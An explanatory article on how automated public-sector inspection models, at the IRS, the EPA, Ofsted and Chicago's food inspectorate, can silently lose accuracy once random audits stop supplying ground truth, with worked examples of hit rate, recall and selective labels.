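# Silent Degradation of Automated Public-Sector Inspection When Ground Truth Stops Being Collected

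## How inspection works and how automated inspection is scored

A public inspection is an official check on whether a person, business or structure meets a legal requirement. Tax agencies audit returns, food officers inspect restaurant kitchens, school inspectors observe lessons, and engineers measure railway track. No agency can check everything it oversees, so officials have to choose what to inspect. They used to choose by rota, in response to complaints, or from experience. Many public bodies now use statistical models to make some of these choices and sensors to do some of the checking. Automated inspection means using a model or sensor system, instead of human inspectors, to judge cases or to choose which cases humans examine.

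The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has ranked tax returns by a mathematical score since 1969, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Fewer people now work alongside such models. The IRS cut more than a quarter of its staff in 2025 and had barely added to its headcount in 2026, according to Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026).

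Once an agency uses a model to choose where to send inspectors, it finds problems mainly in the places the model selects. If a new kind of fraud or fault appears and the model misses it, inspectors don't find or record it, and the agency's reports look as good as before. Silent degradation is a fall in a model's real accuracy that doesn't show up in any routinely collected figure.

### What inspections are for

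Inspections detect problems and allow the agency to order a repair, a repayment or a fine. The prospect of a visit also deters people who will never receive one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2005) described its own work similarly, with monitoring to detect violations and enforcement to correct them and deter others. TIGTA cites preliminary results that Alan Plumley presented in 2002, which gave strong evidence that tax audits increase voluntary compliance.

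The remaining purpose of inspection is measurement. An officer who visits every restaurant in a town once a year learns what share of the kitchens are dirty, and the next year's visits show whether that share has changed. This statistic is a by-product of the routine visits, so it rarely has its own budget, and the agency loses it when it switches to visiting only suspect kitchens.

The EPA has struggled for years to measure compliance rates. *Overcoming Obstacles to Measuring Compliance* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2007) found that states mainly inspected sites where they expected a violation, which biases compliance rates calculated from those visits. The EPA could report how many inspections it had made, but not how many regulated facilities complied. Its enforcement office ran pilot studies in a few industries, including petroleum refining, between 2000 and 2004, and gave budget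 shortfalls as one reason for not going further. States also objected that random visits may find nothing and that inspectors' time was better spent on known offenders. The EPA accepted a recommendation to plan for statistical methods, but fourteen years later the EPA Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the agency still did not measure or report noncompliance rates. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises governments on regulation, holds that governments should judge inspectorates by improvements in compliance and public well-being, but an agency cannot show that compliance has improved without a compliance rate.

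Some agencies do set aside inspections for measurement. The 2007 review covered five federal programmes that used statistical samples. The workplace safety regulator, one of the five, used 55 percent of its inspection resources for sampled inspections and the rest for complaints and known violations. Managers of these programmes said that random visits had uncovered unknown risks and shown whether their targeting worked. The inspector general picked the five because they already sampled, so they show that sampling is feasible but not that it is common. Few of the seven states that the reviewers also surveyed used statistical methods.

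### Three forms of automation

In the mildest form of automation, a model ranks the cases and humans inspect those at the top. This is largely how the IRS audits claims for refundable tax credits, which people can receive even if they owe no tax. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the process in *Tax Enforcement* (2024). A program called the Dependent Database compares returns with outside records, such as child custody data, and applies a set of rules. Another model then assigns a risk score to each return that breaks a rule. The IRS audits from the highest score downward until it has filled its planned workload. GAO found that some risk scores in the program had not changed since 2001. An auditor still examines every selected return, but this process produces no findings on returns below the cutoff.

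A model can also replace the first human screening. IRS employees called classifiers used to read individual returns and decide which items, if any, to audit. A machine-learning model now computes an expected amount for each line a taxpayer has filled in, compares it with the reported amount, and passes the three most suspicious items to the auditor along with the return. The auditor may drop items or add others. TIGTA reported that the IRS moved 14 classifiers to audit work and expected about $26 million a year in additional tax from the change. The agency had a reasonable case for the change, since classifiers had reached different results on the same returns, and it ran a controlled pilot before switching. The loss is harder to estimate, because a person reading a whole return may notice an oddity that no model looks for.

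In the most complete form of automation, a sensor replaces the visit. A satellite image shows whether a farmer has mown a field, or instruments on a train record the shape of the rails, and software turns the reading into a verdict or an alert. The agency can observe every field instead of the few that an inspector could reach, but it loses the visit that would have shown whether the reading was right, unless it sends somebody out to check.

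### Hit rate and recall

A case is one thing that an agency could inspect, such as a tax return, a benefit claim, a restaurant, a school, a field or a stretch of track. Ground truth is the actual state of the case, as established by a check independent of the model. A label is the recorded result of such a check, and developers use labels to train or test models. A label can differ from ground truth, for example when an inspector overlooks a faulty fridge and records a clean kitchen.

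A flagged case is one that the model marks for inspection or action. A targeted inspection is one prompted by a flag or an official's suspicion. A random audit is a full check of a case chosen by chance with a known probability, whatever the model's output.

Hit rate and recall measure how well the flags work. The hit rate, or precision, is the share of flagged and inspected cases in which inspectors find a real problem. Calculating it requires only the results of those inspections. Recall is the share of all real problems that the model flags, so calculating it requires a count of every problem, including those in cases nobody inspected.

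A hypothetical agency shows how far hit rate and recall can diverge. It handles 100,000 cases a year, of which 5,000 have a problem. Its model flags 5,000 cases, and inspectors, who are assumed to make no mistakes, visit all of them and find 3,000 problems. The hit rate is 3,000 out of 5,000 flagged cases, or 60%. Recall is 3,000 out of 5,000 actual problems, also 60%, because the number of flags happens to equal the number of problems this year.

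Two years later, a new kind of problem has appeared in 5,000 more cases, and the model flags none of them. The old kind is as common as before, and the model is still as good at catching it.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | In the agency's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Flagged and inspected | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Problems found | 3,000 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% | Yes |
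| Real problems | 5,000 | 10,000 | No |
| Problems missed | 2,000 | 7,000 | No |
| Recall | 60% | 30% | No |

Every figure that the agency collects is the same in both years. The arithmetic behind this is short:

recall = hit rate × (flagged cases ÷ real problems)

The hit rate and the number of flags have stayed the same while the number of real problems has doubled, so recall has halved. Problems now exist in 7.4% of the 95,000 unflagged cases, up from 2.1%, but the agency cannot calculate either percentage because it has no findings from those cases.

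The model would still look much better than random selection. In year 1, inspectors who picked 5,000 cases at random would have found about 250 problems, a twelfth of what the model found. In year 3 they would have found about 500, a sixth of what the model found. But about 250 of those 500 would have been of the new kind, and the model's 5,000 flags found none of these.

A hit rate can improve while recall falls, so an agency that rewards a high hit rate also rewards inspecting fewer cases. If the agency had inspected only the 2,500 highest-scoring cases in year 1 and found 2,000 problems, its hit rate would have risen to 80% and its recall would have dropped to 40%.

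The IRS relies on a figure of this kind, the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that end without a change to the tax return. A low no-change rate corresponds to a high hit rate. TIGTA described it as a key measure of how well the IRS selects returns, and GAO called it the primary measure for the Dependent Database. The rate also depends on what the agency counts as a finding. When a taxpayer does not answer the letters in a pre-refund audit, the IRS withholds the refund and records a change. In fiscal years 2017 to 2022, between 25 and 36 percent of Dependent Database audits closed because the taxpayer did not respond. GAO warned that some of these taxpayers may have filed correctly. IRS officials answered that past research did not suggest many of them were eligible, but the agency agreed to calculate the rate with and without non-response cases. If 1,500 of the invented agency's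 3,000 hits were unanswered letters, its inspectors would have confirmed a problem in only 30% of flagged cases.

### What makes a failure silent

In the invented agency, the model catches 60% of the old problems in year 3, just as it did in year 1. It fails because the cases changed, not because the model broke. This is silent degradation because real accuracy fell and no routinely collected figure changed.

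An outage meets neither condition. If the scoring system crashes, inspectors receive no list and someone calls the IT department. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates operational monitoring, which tracks whether a system maintains consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which tracks whether it still works as intended. It lists missing ground truth and the difficulty of detecting degradation among the main barriers to functionality monitoring.

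A jump in false alarms is a visible loss of accuracy. If a redesigned form caused the model to make more errors, and inspectors found problems in only 1,000 of the 5,000 cases it flagged, the hit rate would fall to 20% and inspectors would complain. The drop may take time to appear, because inspections can be slow. TIGTA noted that the corporate and partnership audits the IRS closed in fiscal year 2023 took more than a year on average. But the hit rate does eventually fall without anyone setting up a special check.

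Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, similarly sorts failures of AI systems by how they are discovered. Immediate failures set off an alert within minutes, people discover delayed failures within hours or days, and silent failures are found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent. That share is a poor guide to public inspection because one researcher compiled the list with a focus on language models, and it cannot include failures that nobody ever discovered. Bajaj's distinction between two kinds of blindness is more useful here. Blindness is incidental if an existing signal would reveal the failure if someone monitored it, and structural if no available signal would. The invented agency is structurally blind if the new problem leaves no trace in the data available for every case. It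 then has to create a new signal by inspecting cases that the model passed.

An agency's records may look the same whether its model has degraded or was poor from the start. If the invented agency had launched its model in year 3 with recall of 30% from the first day, its records would match those in the table exactly, even though the model had not degraded. One good test before launch would reveal that a model was poor, but detecting later degradation requires repeated checks after launch. The IRS had mainly tested its models before launch. TIGTA found that the IRS's pilots and its tests against past audit results all took place before deployment, and that it lacked a sufficient process for evaluating models already in use. The IRS agreed to draw up measurement plans, subject to staffing.

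### How ground truth stops being collected

Medical researchers know this difficulty from testing diagnostic scans. Catalog of Bias' *Partial reference bias* describes a study of a scan for lung cancer in which only patients with a positive scan went on to a biopsy, so the biopsies could not reveal tumours that the scan had missed. The quality checklist in *How does study quality affect the results of a diagnostic meta-analysis?* has separate items for this and related faults, and three of them have close counterparts in public inspection. An agency can lose its ground truth in at least five ways:

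- Routine visits end, and with them the findings on cases that nobody suspected.
- Inspectors check only flagged cases, so a case that the model passes never receives a label (the medical term is partial verification bias).
- Managers cut the random sample, often the cheapest-looking saving because random audits find fewer problems per visit than targeted inspections do.
- Inspectors see the model's score before they look, and a label that follows the score is no longer an independent check on it (diagnostic review bias).
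- The reference comes from the same sensor, as when staff check a satellite's verdict on a field by looking at the same satellite image (incorporation bias).

The IRS has avoided some of these losses in its models for large businesses. TIGTA reported that the employees who review corporate returns selected by one model do not see its scores. For large partnerships, the agency was reviewing a sample of returns that its model had rated as free of risk, after GAO recommended better testing. Hiding the scores keeps reviewers' judgement independent, but only the partnership sample can reveal problems in returns that the model passed.

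## What stays unknown about the cases a model does not flag

The invented agency's findings are selective labels, which exist only for cases selected for examination by an earlier decision. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* and used bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant skips the hearing only if the judge released that defendant. Medical researchers encountered the problem earlier, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical version to 1983 work by Begg and Greenes on verification bias, the fault in the lung-scan study.

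### The missing term

Three symbols are enough for a definition. X stands for the features an agency has on record for a case, such as a restaurant's size and past scores. Y is 1 if the case really has a problem and 0 if it doesn't. D is 1 if somebody inspects the case and 0 if nobody does. The agency wants P(Y=1 | X), the share of cases with features X that have a problem. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out, a model trained on inspection results estimates P(Y=1 | X, D=1) instead, which is the share among inspected cases. The two are related like this:

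P(Y=1 | X) = P(Y=1 | X, D=1) × P(D=1 | X) + P(Y=1 | X, D=0) × P(D=0 | X)

The agency can work out three of the four terms on the right-hand side from its own files. It has no data on the fourth, P(Y=1 | X, D=0), the problem rate among uninspected cases with the same features.

Suppose 1,000 restaurants look identical on paper. Officers visit 100 of them, mostly because of a complaint or a bad smell, and find 40 dirty kitchens. Of the 900 they don't visit, 45 are dirty. The true rate is 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%, but a model trained on the visits will estimate it at 40%. Adjusting for the recorded features can't correct the error, because the smell isn't in the database. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) gives a medical example, in which a doctor orders a test because a patient is visibly in pain, but the pain isn't recorded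 in the data.

Unrecorded knowledge can also lead a model to learn something false. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* examines models that predict acute heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors decide whom to send for the definitive test partly from information that isn't in the trace. Patients who are tested despite an unremarkable trace are therefore often ill, and a model can learn to treat an unremarkable trace as a warning sign. Evaluating the model on tested patients would not expose the mistake, because the pattern holds among them and is absent only among untested patients.

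Selective labels also make it hard for an agency to compare its current model with a possible replacement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from consulting for a small-loans company. Repayment records made it easy to judge the software where it was stricter than the loan officers, but there were no records for loans that it would have made and the officers had refused. Suppose a new model also flags 5,000 of the invented agency's cases. Inspectors have already visited 3,500 of these and found problems in 2,400, but nobody has inspected the other 1,500. The new model's hit rate could be anywhere from 48% (if none of the 1,500 has a problem) to 78% (if all of them do). The old model's hit rate is 60%, so the agency can't tell from its files which model is better.

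### Why a fixed threshold is the worst case

Most standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples require positivity, meaning that every case has some chance of selection, however small. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova consider this assumption rarely reasonable under selective labels, even when humans make the decisions. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the state may have no records of how such defendants behave when released. A model trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to those arrested for murder.

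Human inspectors leave scattered blind spots, because they disagree, follow tips and sometimes pick a file on a whim. When an agency inspects only cases above a fixed cutoff, as the IRS does with its Dependent Database, everything below the cutoff becomes one blind spot. The probability of inspection, P(D=1 | X), is exactly zero for all of those cases.

If a score threshold alone decides which cases are inspected, an unrecorded smell or hunch can't make inspected cases differ from uninspected ones with the same features. This helps little, because cases with the same features always fall on the same side of the threshold. Retraining doesn't help either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation that deploys any of a wide range of models then observes only one kind of case, always with the same outcome.

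An agency can estimate how many problems its model misses if every case has a small known chance of inspection. Suppose that in year 3, when the new kind of problem has appeared, the agency gives each of its 95,000 unflagged cases a 1% chance of a visit by lottery. Inspectors make about 950 extra visits and find about 70 problems. Since one unflagged case in 100 was visited, each problem found represents 100, which gives an estimate of 7,000 missed problems. Adding the 3,000 that the model caught gives 10,000 problems and a recall of 30%, which matches the true figure. The same lottery in year 1 would have found about 20 problems and put recall at 60%.

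Inverse probability weighting counts each finding as 1 divided by the probability that its case had of being inspected. The probabilities can differ between cases as long as the agency knows them and none is zero. An estimate from 70 findings is still rough, and one from 20 is rougher, but the error comes from chance in which cases are drawn and shrinks with more visits. Targeted inspections leave an error of unknown size and direction, which more inspections above the same kind of cutoff won't remove.

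### How wide the range is

Without a lottery, the agency can still calculate the highest and lowest possible recall. It has found 3,000 problems and has not inspected 95,000 cases. Recall is 100% if none of those cases has a problem and about 3% (3,000 of 98,000) if all of them do. This range is the same in year 1 and year 3. Balachandar and colleagues make the same point about untested patients, who could all have the disease or all be free of it.

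The figure of 98,000 is absurd, but ruling it out requires an assumption, and mild assumptions rule out little. The agency might assume that unflagged cases are no worse than flagged ones, which have a 60% problem rate. A stronger assumption is that they are no worse than the lower-scoring half of the flagged cases, where inspectors found 1,000 problems in 2,500 visits in year 1, a rate of 40%.

| Assumption about the 95,000 unseen cases | Most problems they can contain | Possible recall |
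|---|---|---|
| None | 95,000 | 3% to 100% |
| Problem rate no higher than in flagged cases (60%) | 57,000 | 5% to 100% |
| Problem rate no higher than in the lower-scoring flagged cases (40%) | 38,000 | 7% to 100% |
| The total number of problems is known to be 5,000 | 2,000 | 60% |

The first three rows hold in both years, so they can't distinguish a recall of 60% from one of 30%. Only the last row can, but it requires a count of all problems, which the agency doesn't have. If the agency reused the year 1 count of 5,000 in year 3, it would calculate a recall of 60% when the true figure was 30%.

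Inspectors can at least use the range to decide where to look next. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives the equivalent range for tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases, and calculates how much each further outcome would narrow it. Ranking the unseen groups by how much they would narrow the range per unit of cost gives the best way to spend a fixed checking budget, at least for that objective and with the model and its threshold held fixed.

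### Assumptions that narrow the range

Researchers can narrow the answer from existing files in several ways. These methods rely on different assumptions, and most need something that human inspectors used to supply.

The most common assumption is that no unrecorded factor influenced who got inspected. If that holds, and every kind of case had some chance of inspection (positivity), inspected cases can stand in for uninspected ones with the same features. Inverse probability weighting then works even without a lottery, because the analyst can estimate each case's chance of inspection from past decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains single figures instead of ranges only under these two conditions. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that existing computer science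 methods for selectively observed data assume the first condition, and warns that ignoring unrecorded factors gives inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. An agency that selects cases only by a score threshold meets the first condition but not the second, because it never inspects low-scoring cases. Its old files may still contain inspections of such cases from when officers chose, but those describe the population as it was then.

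Analysts can use differences between decision-makers to work around unrecorded factors. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues call their method contraction. It needs judges who receive cases at random and who differ in how readily they release people. The analyst starts with the most lenient judge, whose releases provide the most outcomes, and has the model rank those released defendants by risk. The analyst then removes the riskiest defendants until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the failure-to-appear rate of those who remain with that of the defendants the stricter judge released.

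An officer who inspects many cases is the inspection counterpart of a lenient judge. Suppose two officers each get 1,000 cases at random, and the first inspects 300 while the second inspects 100. The agency uses the model to select the 100 riskiest of the first officer's 300 inspected cases, then compares the number of problems in them with the number the second officer found. This is a fair test of the model at 100 inspections per 1,000 cases, and the same method works for any inspection rate up to 300 per 1,000. It gives no information about the 700 cases the first officer did not inspect. Once a single cutoff applies to everyone, all officers inspect at the same rate and the method can no longer be used.

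A randomised trial can go further. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that if an agency makes real decisions both with and without a model's help, it can calculate the difference in accuracy between the two processes, but not the accuracy of either. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of problems, so the unknown total cancels out. If officers who see the model's score find 1,600 problems in one random half of the cases, and officers who don't see it find 1,300 in the other half, the first group missed about 300 fewer, whatever the total is. An agency could learn this way that its model helps without knowing whether recall is 60% or 6%. It also has to keep a human-only group running, which is usually the expense that automation was meant to remove.

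De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova use agreement between experts to fill in missing labels. They studied 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County between 2010 and 2014. A caseworker decides whether to investigate each referral, and only the files of investigated referrals show whether the child was later removed from home. The researchers trained a model to predict the caseworkers' decisions. Where it put the chance of an investigation below 5%, they assumed the caseworkers were right and added the referral to the training data as a case with no removal.

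Treating caseworkers' confident dismissals as correct made no difference to overall performance on the real referrals, probably because caseworkers were seldom that sure about dismissing a call. The researchers also altered the data so that confident caseworkers were always right. On this version, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the calls that caseworkers had confidently dismissed, but this was visible only when the test included those calls. The experiment shows that a model can look accurate on labelled cases and be wrong on others, but it can't show that real caseworkers' confident dismissals are reliable.

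The later version, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. In the invented agency, the new problem appears in cases that officers may always have waved through. A method that treats officers' past agreement as ground truth would label those cases clean and train the next model to pass them with more confidence.

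Balachandar and colleagues model each patient's risk as a sum of recorded features and one unrecorded factor, and let the chance of a test rise with that risk. This model alone determines little, so they add two constraints based on facts from outside the records. For the prevalence constraint, they set the overall disease rate to a figure from public statistics. For the expertise constraint, they assume that certain features, such as height, affect who gets a breast cancer test only through their effect on risk.

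The researchers tested the method on 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. Without the prevalence constraint, the model inferred that risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts medical knowledge. Setting the overall rate at 2% removed this error. The researchers could also check the model's predictions for some untested women who returned for a later visit. Among these women, cancer occurred in 4.1% of the fifth the model rated riskiest and 1.6% of the fifth it rated safest.

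This is the most encouraging result of the group, but it depends on a cancer rate that someone else had measured. Few inspectorates have a comparable rate, as the EPA's case showed, and an agency that lets its last measured rate go out of date gets a precise but wrong answer, as in the bottom row of the table above.

### England's outstanding schools

England had this problem with its best-rated schools. Outstanding was the highest of the four grades given by Ofsted, the national schools inspectorate. From 2012 to 2020, the government exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspection. According to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022), inspectors could still visit an exempt school if a risk assessment raised concerns or if the school changed substantially, for example by adding an age group. The paper reports that about 3,900 schools were outstanding at the start,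 and that some 1,400 of them kept the grade to the end because nobody inspected them.

Ofsted's risk assessment had two stages, a statistical one and then a desk review in which a senior inspector also looked at complaints and warning notices. The statistical stage first used preset thresholds. Tes, an education magazine, reported the switch to supervised machine learning, in which software fits a rule to past cases with known answers. The switch took effect in the summer term of 2018. Leading Learner's *Ofsted's New Good and Outstanding Risk Assessment Machine* (2018), a blog post, quotes Ofsted's first note on the method. The training data were inspection outcomes from 2016/17, pupils' progress and attainment, the school workforce census and parents' answers to a questionnaire. Ofsted's *Risk assessment methodology* (2019) describes the same procedure with outcomes from 2017/18. Inspectors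 did not see the scores.

Ofsted coded each past outcome as either "Good or better" or "Less than good", and the model estimated the probability of the latter. An outstanding school that had slipped to good therefore counted as a success. The labels also came only from schools that Ofsted had inspected, and the exempt schools among them were mostly ones that had already caused concern.

The gap drew public concern well before the exemption ended. The National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools* (2018) counted 1,620 schools that had not been inspected for six years or more, including 296 that had not been inspected for at least ten, and concluded that independent assurance about schools had fallen. Ministers asked for more visits to exempt schools, and Ofsted inspected 382 in 2018/19, up from 149 the year before, according to Whittaker's *Twofold rise in secondaries losing 'outstanding'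 rating under Ofsted clampdown*.

Full inspections resumed in September 2021, starting with the schools that had waited longest. In 2021/22, Ofsted gave 371 previously exempt schools a graded inspection, on average more than 13 years after their previous one. Repeated risk assessments had never raised enough concern about any of these schools to trigger a visit.

| Outstanding schools inspected | Inspections | Kept the grade | Fell to good | Fell below good |
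|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2020, usually because of a concern | 2,900 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 2018/19 alone | 382 | 16% | 55% | 28% |
| 2021/22, previously exempt, longest gaps first | 371 | 17% | 62% | 21% |
| 2022/23, previously exempt | about 540 | 20% | 67% | 13% |

The last column matches the model's target. Over the whole exemption period, 20% of inspections of exempt schools ended in a grade below good. Among schools that the risk assessments had not flagged, the figure was 21%. If the assessments had separated weak schools from strong ones, the unflagged schools should have had clearly better results. But the comparison is loose, and Ofsted cautions against reading much into it. Some of the 2,900 visits followed a structural change rather than a warning sign, and the risk assessments look somewhat more useful when compared with the 28% from 2018/19.

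Ofsted also introduced a new inspection framework in September 2019, which gave more weight to the curriculum and set a higher bar for the top grade. When the exemption ended, 82% of the exempt schools had not been inspected under either the new framework or the previous one. About a fifth had last had a lighter "reduced tariff" visit between 2006 and 2009, so some may not have deserved the grade even then. Ofsted accepts that a lower grade may reflect a decline that happened years earlier, under a different head. The new framework can't be the whole explanation for the lower grades, because only 16% of the exempt schools inspected in 2018/19, when the old framework was still in force, kept the top grade. However, Ofsted had selected those schools for inspection, so they are weak evidence about the schools it hadn't selected.

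Ofsted's *Main findings* (2023) reported that the share of previously exempt schools falling below good dropped from 22% in 2021/22 (a slightly revised figure) to 13% the next year. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) reported that 39% of all outstanding schools with a graded inspection in 2023/24 kept the grade, up from 16% two years earlier, and only 6% fell below good. Ofsted told Whittaker there was "no clear reason" for the improvement (*More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*). School leaders and researchers suggested that the schools that had gone longest without inspection were inspected first, that the earliest inspections made no allowance for the pandemic, that schools had learned what the new framework rewarded, and that inspectors may have become reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to the death of Ruth Perry,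 a head teacher.

Some of that improvement had nothing to do with the exemption, because 2021/22 was a hard year for other schools too. Among schools previously graded good, which had never been exempt, the share dropping below good at a graded inspection went from 39% in 2021/22 to 25% and then 22%. But the rate for outstanding schools fell much further in proportion, as one would expect if the most neglected schools were also the weakest.

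The best comparison comes from 2023/24, when inspectors made shorter, ungraded visits to outstanding schools, some previously exempt and some not. They doubted that the school would keep its grade in 38% of previously exempt schools and in 26% of the others. Both groups were visited in the same year under the same framework, so neither factor can explain the gap. But the groups differ in makeup, because nursery and special schools were never exempt, and each group had only about 180 schools.

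The figures support a fairly modest conclusion. Roughly 78 of the 371 schools were below good, and years of data-based risk assessment had not prompted anyone to inspect them. The model was not built to find the 62% that slipped to good. The figures don't prove that exemption made schools worse, although Amanda Spielman, then chief inspector, came close to that reading when she told reporters that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better", as quoted in The Independent's *Ofsted downgrades more than 80% of outstanding schools inspected last year*. They also offer little evidence about machine learning, because it was introduced in 2018 and the pandemic stopped routine inspections in March 2020, so risk assessment relied on preset thresholds for most of the exemption.

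The published statistics did not show the problem. Outstanding schools made up 20% of all schools in 2012 and 19% in 2021, because uninspected schools kept their old grades. By August 2024, after inspections had resumed, the share was 14%. The first year of resumed inspections was also a poor guide to the remaining schools, because Ofsted started with those that had gone longest without inspection instead of choosing at random. Applying the 21% from 2021/22 to all the exempt schools would therefore have overestimated the problem.

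The pandemic left Ofsted short of labels for training its model. One edition of its *Risk assessment methodology for good state-funded schools* gives 2018/19 as the latest full year of inspection outcomes available for training. By the July 2023 edition, since withdrawn as out of date, Ofsted had changed how it used the model, which now covered only schools graded good and helped decide whether each would get a graded or an ungraded inspection. Inspectors still visited the good schools that the model rated low-risk, and could report that a school's grade no longer looked right.

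## How reliable inspectors' findings are as ground truth

The calculations so far have assumed that inspectors make no mistakes. Real inspectors overlook problems, report problems that aren't there and interpret the same rule differently. An official who wants to save the cost of random visits could argue that inspectors' findings were therefore never the truth, so a model doesn't need testing against them and an agency loses little when it stops collecting them.

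Inspectors' findings are an imperfect ground truth, but agencies can still use them to check automated inspection models. Agencies can measure inspectors' errors and allow for them, and the models learned from the same inspectors, so they can share those errors.

### How often inspectors disagree and miss things

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial in the health department that covers Seattle and King County. The department randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week visiting restaurants in pairs and scoring the same kitchen separately, and they disagreed 60% of the time. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) adds that inspectors cited major items differently even when they agreed on the food risks, so some of the disagreement was about what the health code required rather than what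 they had seen. In one Seattle restaurant, two inspectors watched staff prepare Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether that was a violation.

The trial also suggests that many violations had gone unrecorded. Across more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups carried out alone, peer review raised the number of violations detected by 17 to 19%, mainly because inspectors who had rarely cited anyone began to do so. Ho notes that detection also varies widely outside food safety. In nuclear safety, individual inspectors' detection rates range from less than 10% to more than 60%.

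When inspectors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but measuring how often they are wrong requires cases whose true condition is known. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) reports on a study that included some such cases. Researchers gave 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies identical tools and ten tasks each on seven test bridges. In the routine tasks, inspectors rated the main parts of a bridge on the national scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Each part received four or five different ratings on average. The researchers predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two, so a deck that averages 5 will sometimes get a 3 or a 7.

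The results were worse when the researchers could check them against a known answer. Only 3.9% of weld inspections correctly reported signs of cracking. Twenty-two teams estimated how much of a concrete deck had delaminated (split into layers below the surface), and six came within five percentage points of the research centre's figure. According to the Federal Highway Administration, ratings varied with inspectors' eyesight, their fear of traffic, the light and the wind. Inspectors who found small defects on one bridge tended to find them on others too, so a bridge's record depends partly on who inspected it.

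The weld result also shows why agreement between inspectors is a poor measure of accuracy. If two inspectors each independently miss 96% of cracked welds, they will agree on more than 90% of cracked welds, nearly always because both missed the crack.

Later bridge research made it easier to account for inspectors' errors. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members* describes 30 hands-on inspections of full-size specimens with known fatigue cracks. The researchers fitted curves for the probability of detecting a crack of a given length, and used them to find the lengths that inspectors detect 50% and 90% of the time. With such a curve, an engineer can treat a report of "no crack" as evidence against long cracks but almost none against short ones.

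### Chicago's restaurant model

Chicago trained a model on findings of this kind. About three dozen inspectors cover more than 15,000 food establishments, most of which get two routine, unannounced visits a year. In 2015 the city's health department began using a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, to set the order of these visits. The model estimates each establishment's chance of a critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard such as food kept at the wrong temperature. It affects only the order of the visits, so inspectors still see every establishment. Selective labels are therefore a minor problem here, and errors in the labels themselves are easier to see.

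The city published its data and code, and *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first independent analysis of the model. The city had trained the model on 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014, of which 14.1% found a critical violation. Ten of the model's 16 features describe the establishment and its surroundings, including past violations, time since the last visit, alcohol and tobacco licences, and nearby burglaries. The other six record which group of inspectors had visited last. To protect inspectors' identities, the city had sorted them into six groups with colour names, based on each inspector's weight in a fuller version of the model.

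| Inspector group | Inspections | Share that found a critical violation | Effect on the modelled odds of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | × 4.7 |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | × 2.6 |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | × 1.2 |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | × 0.8 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | × 0.5 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | × 0.3 |

The inspector's color group mattered more than anything else in the model. A critical violation at the last visit multiplied the odds by about 1.5, and a serious violation, the next grade down, by about 1.4. All else equal, a restaurant with a clean report from a purple inspector scored as riskier than one that an orange, green, yellow or brown inspector had just cited for both kinds of violation.

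Purple inspectors may have been stricter, or they may have inspected dirtier kitchens. The public data aren't enough to tell which, though Kannan and colleagues cite a study of 167,574 restaurant inspections in Tennessee that found large differences among 190 inspectors. If strictness explains much of the gap, the model was partly predicting how readily an inspector writes citations, and it gave low scores to restaurants with dirty kitchens that lenient inspectors had passed. Kannan and colleagues recommended dropping the inspector groups from the model because restaurants don't choose their inspectors.

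The model did well in the city's own test, described in City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in the usual order and found critical violations in 258. Analysts then scored the same establishments and simulated inspecting those with the highest scores first. Inspectors had found 141 of the 258 (55%) in the first half of the work, and would have found 178 (69%) using the model's order. On average, they would have found violations about 7.4 days sooner, although the standard deviation was 25 days and they would have reached some offending restaurants later than they did.

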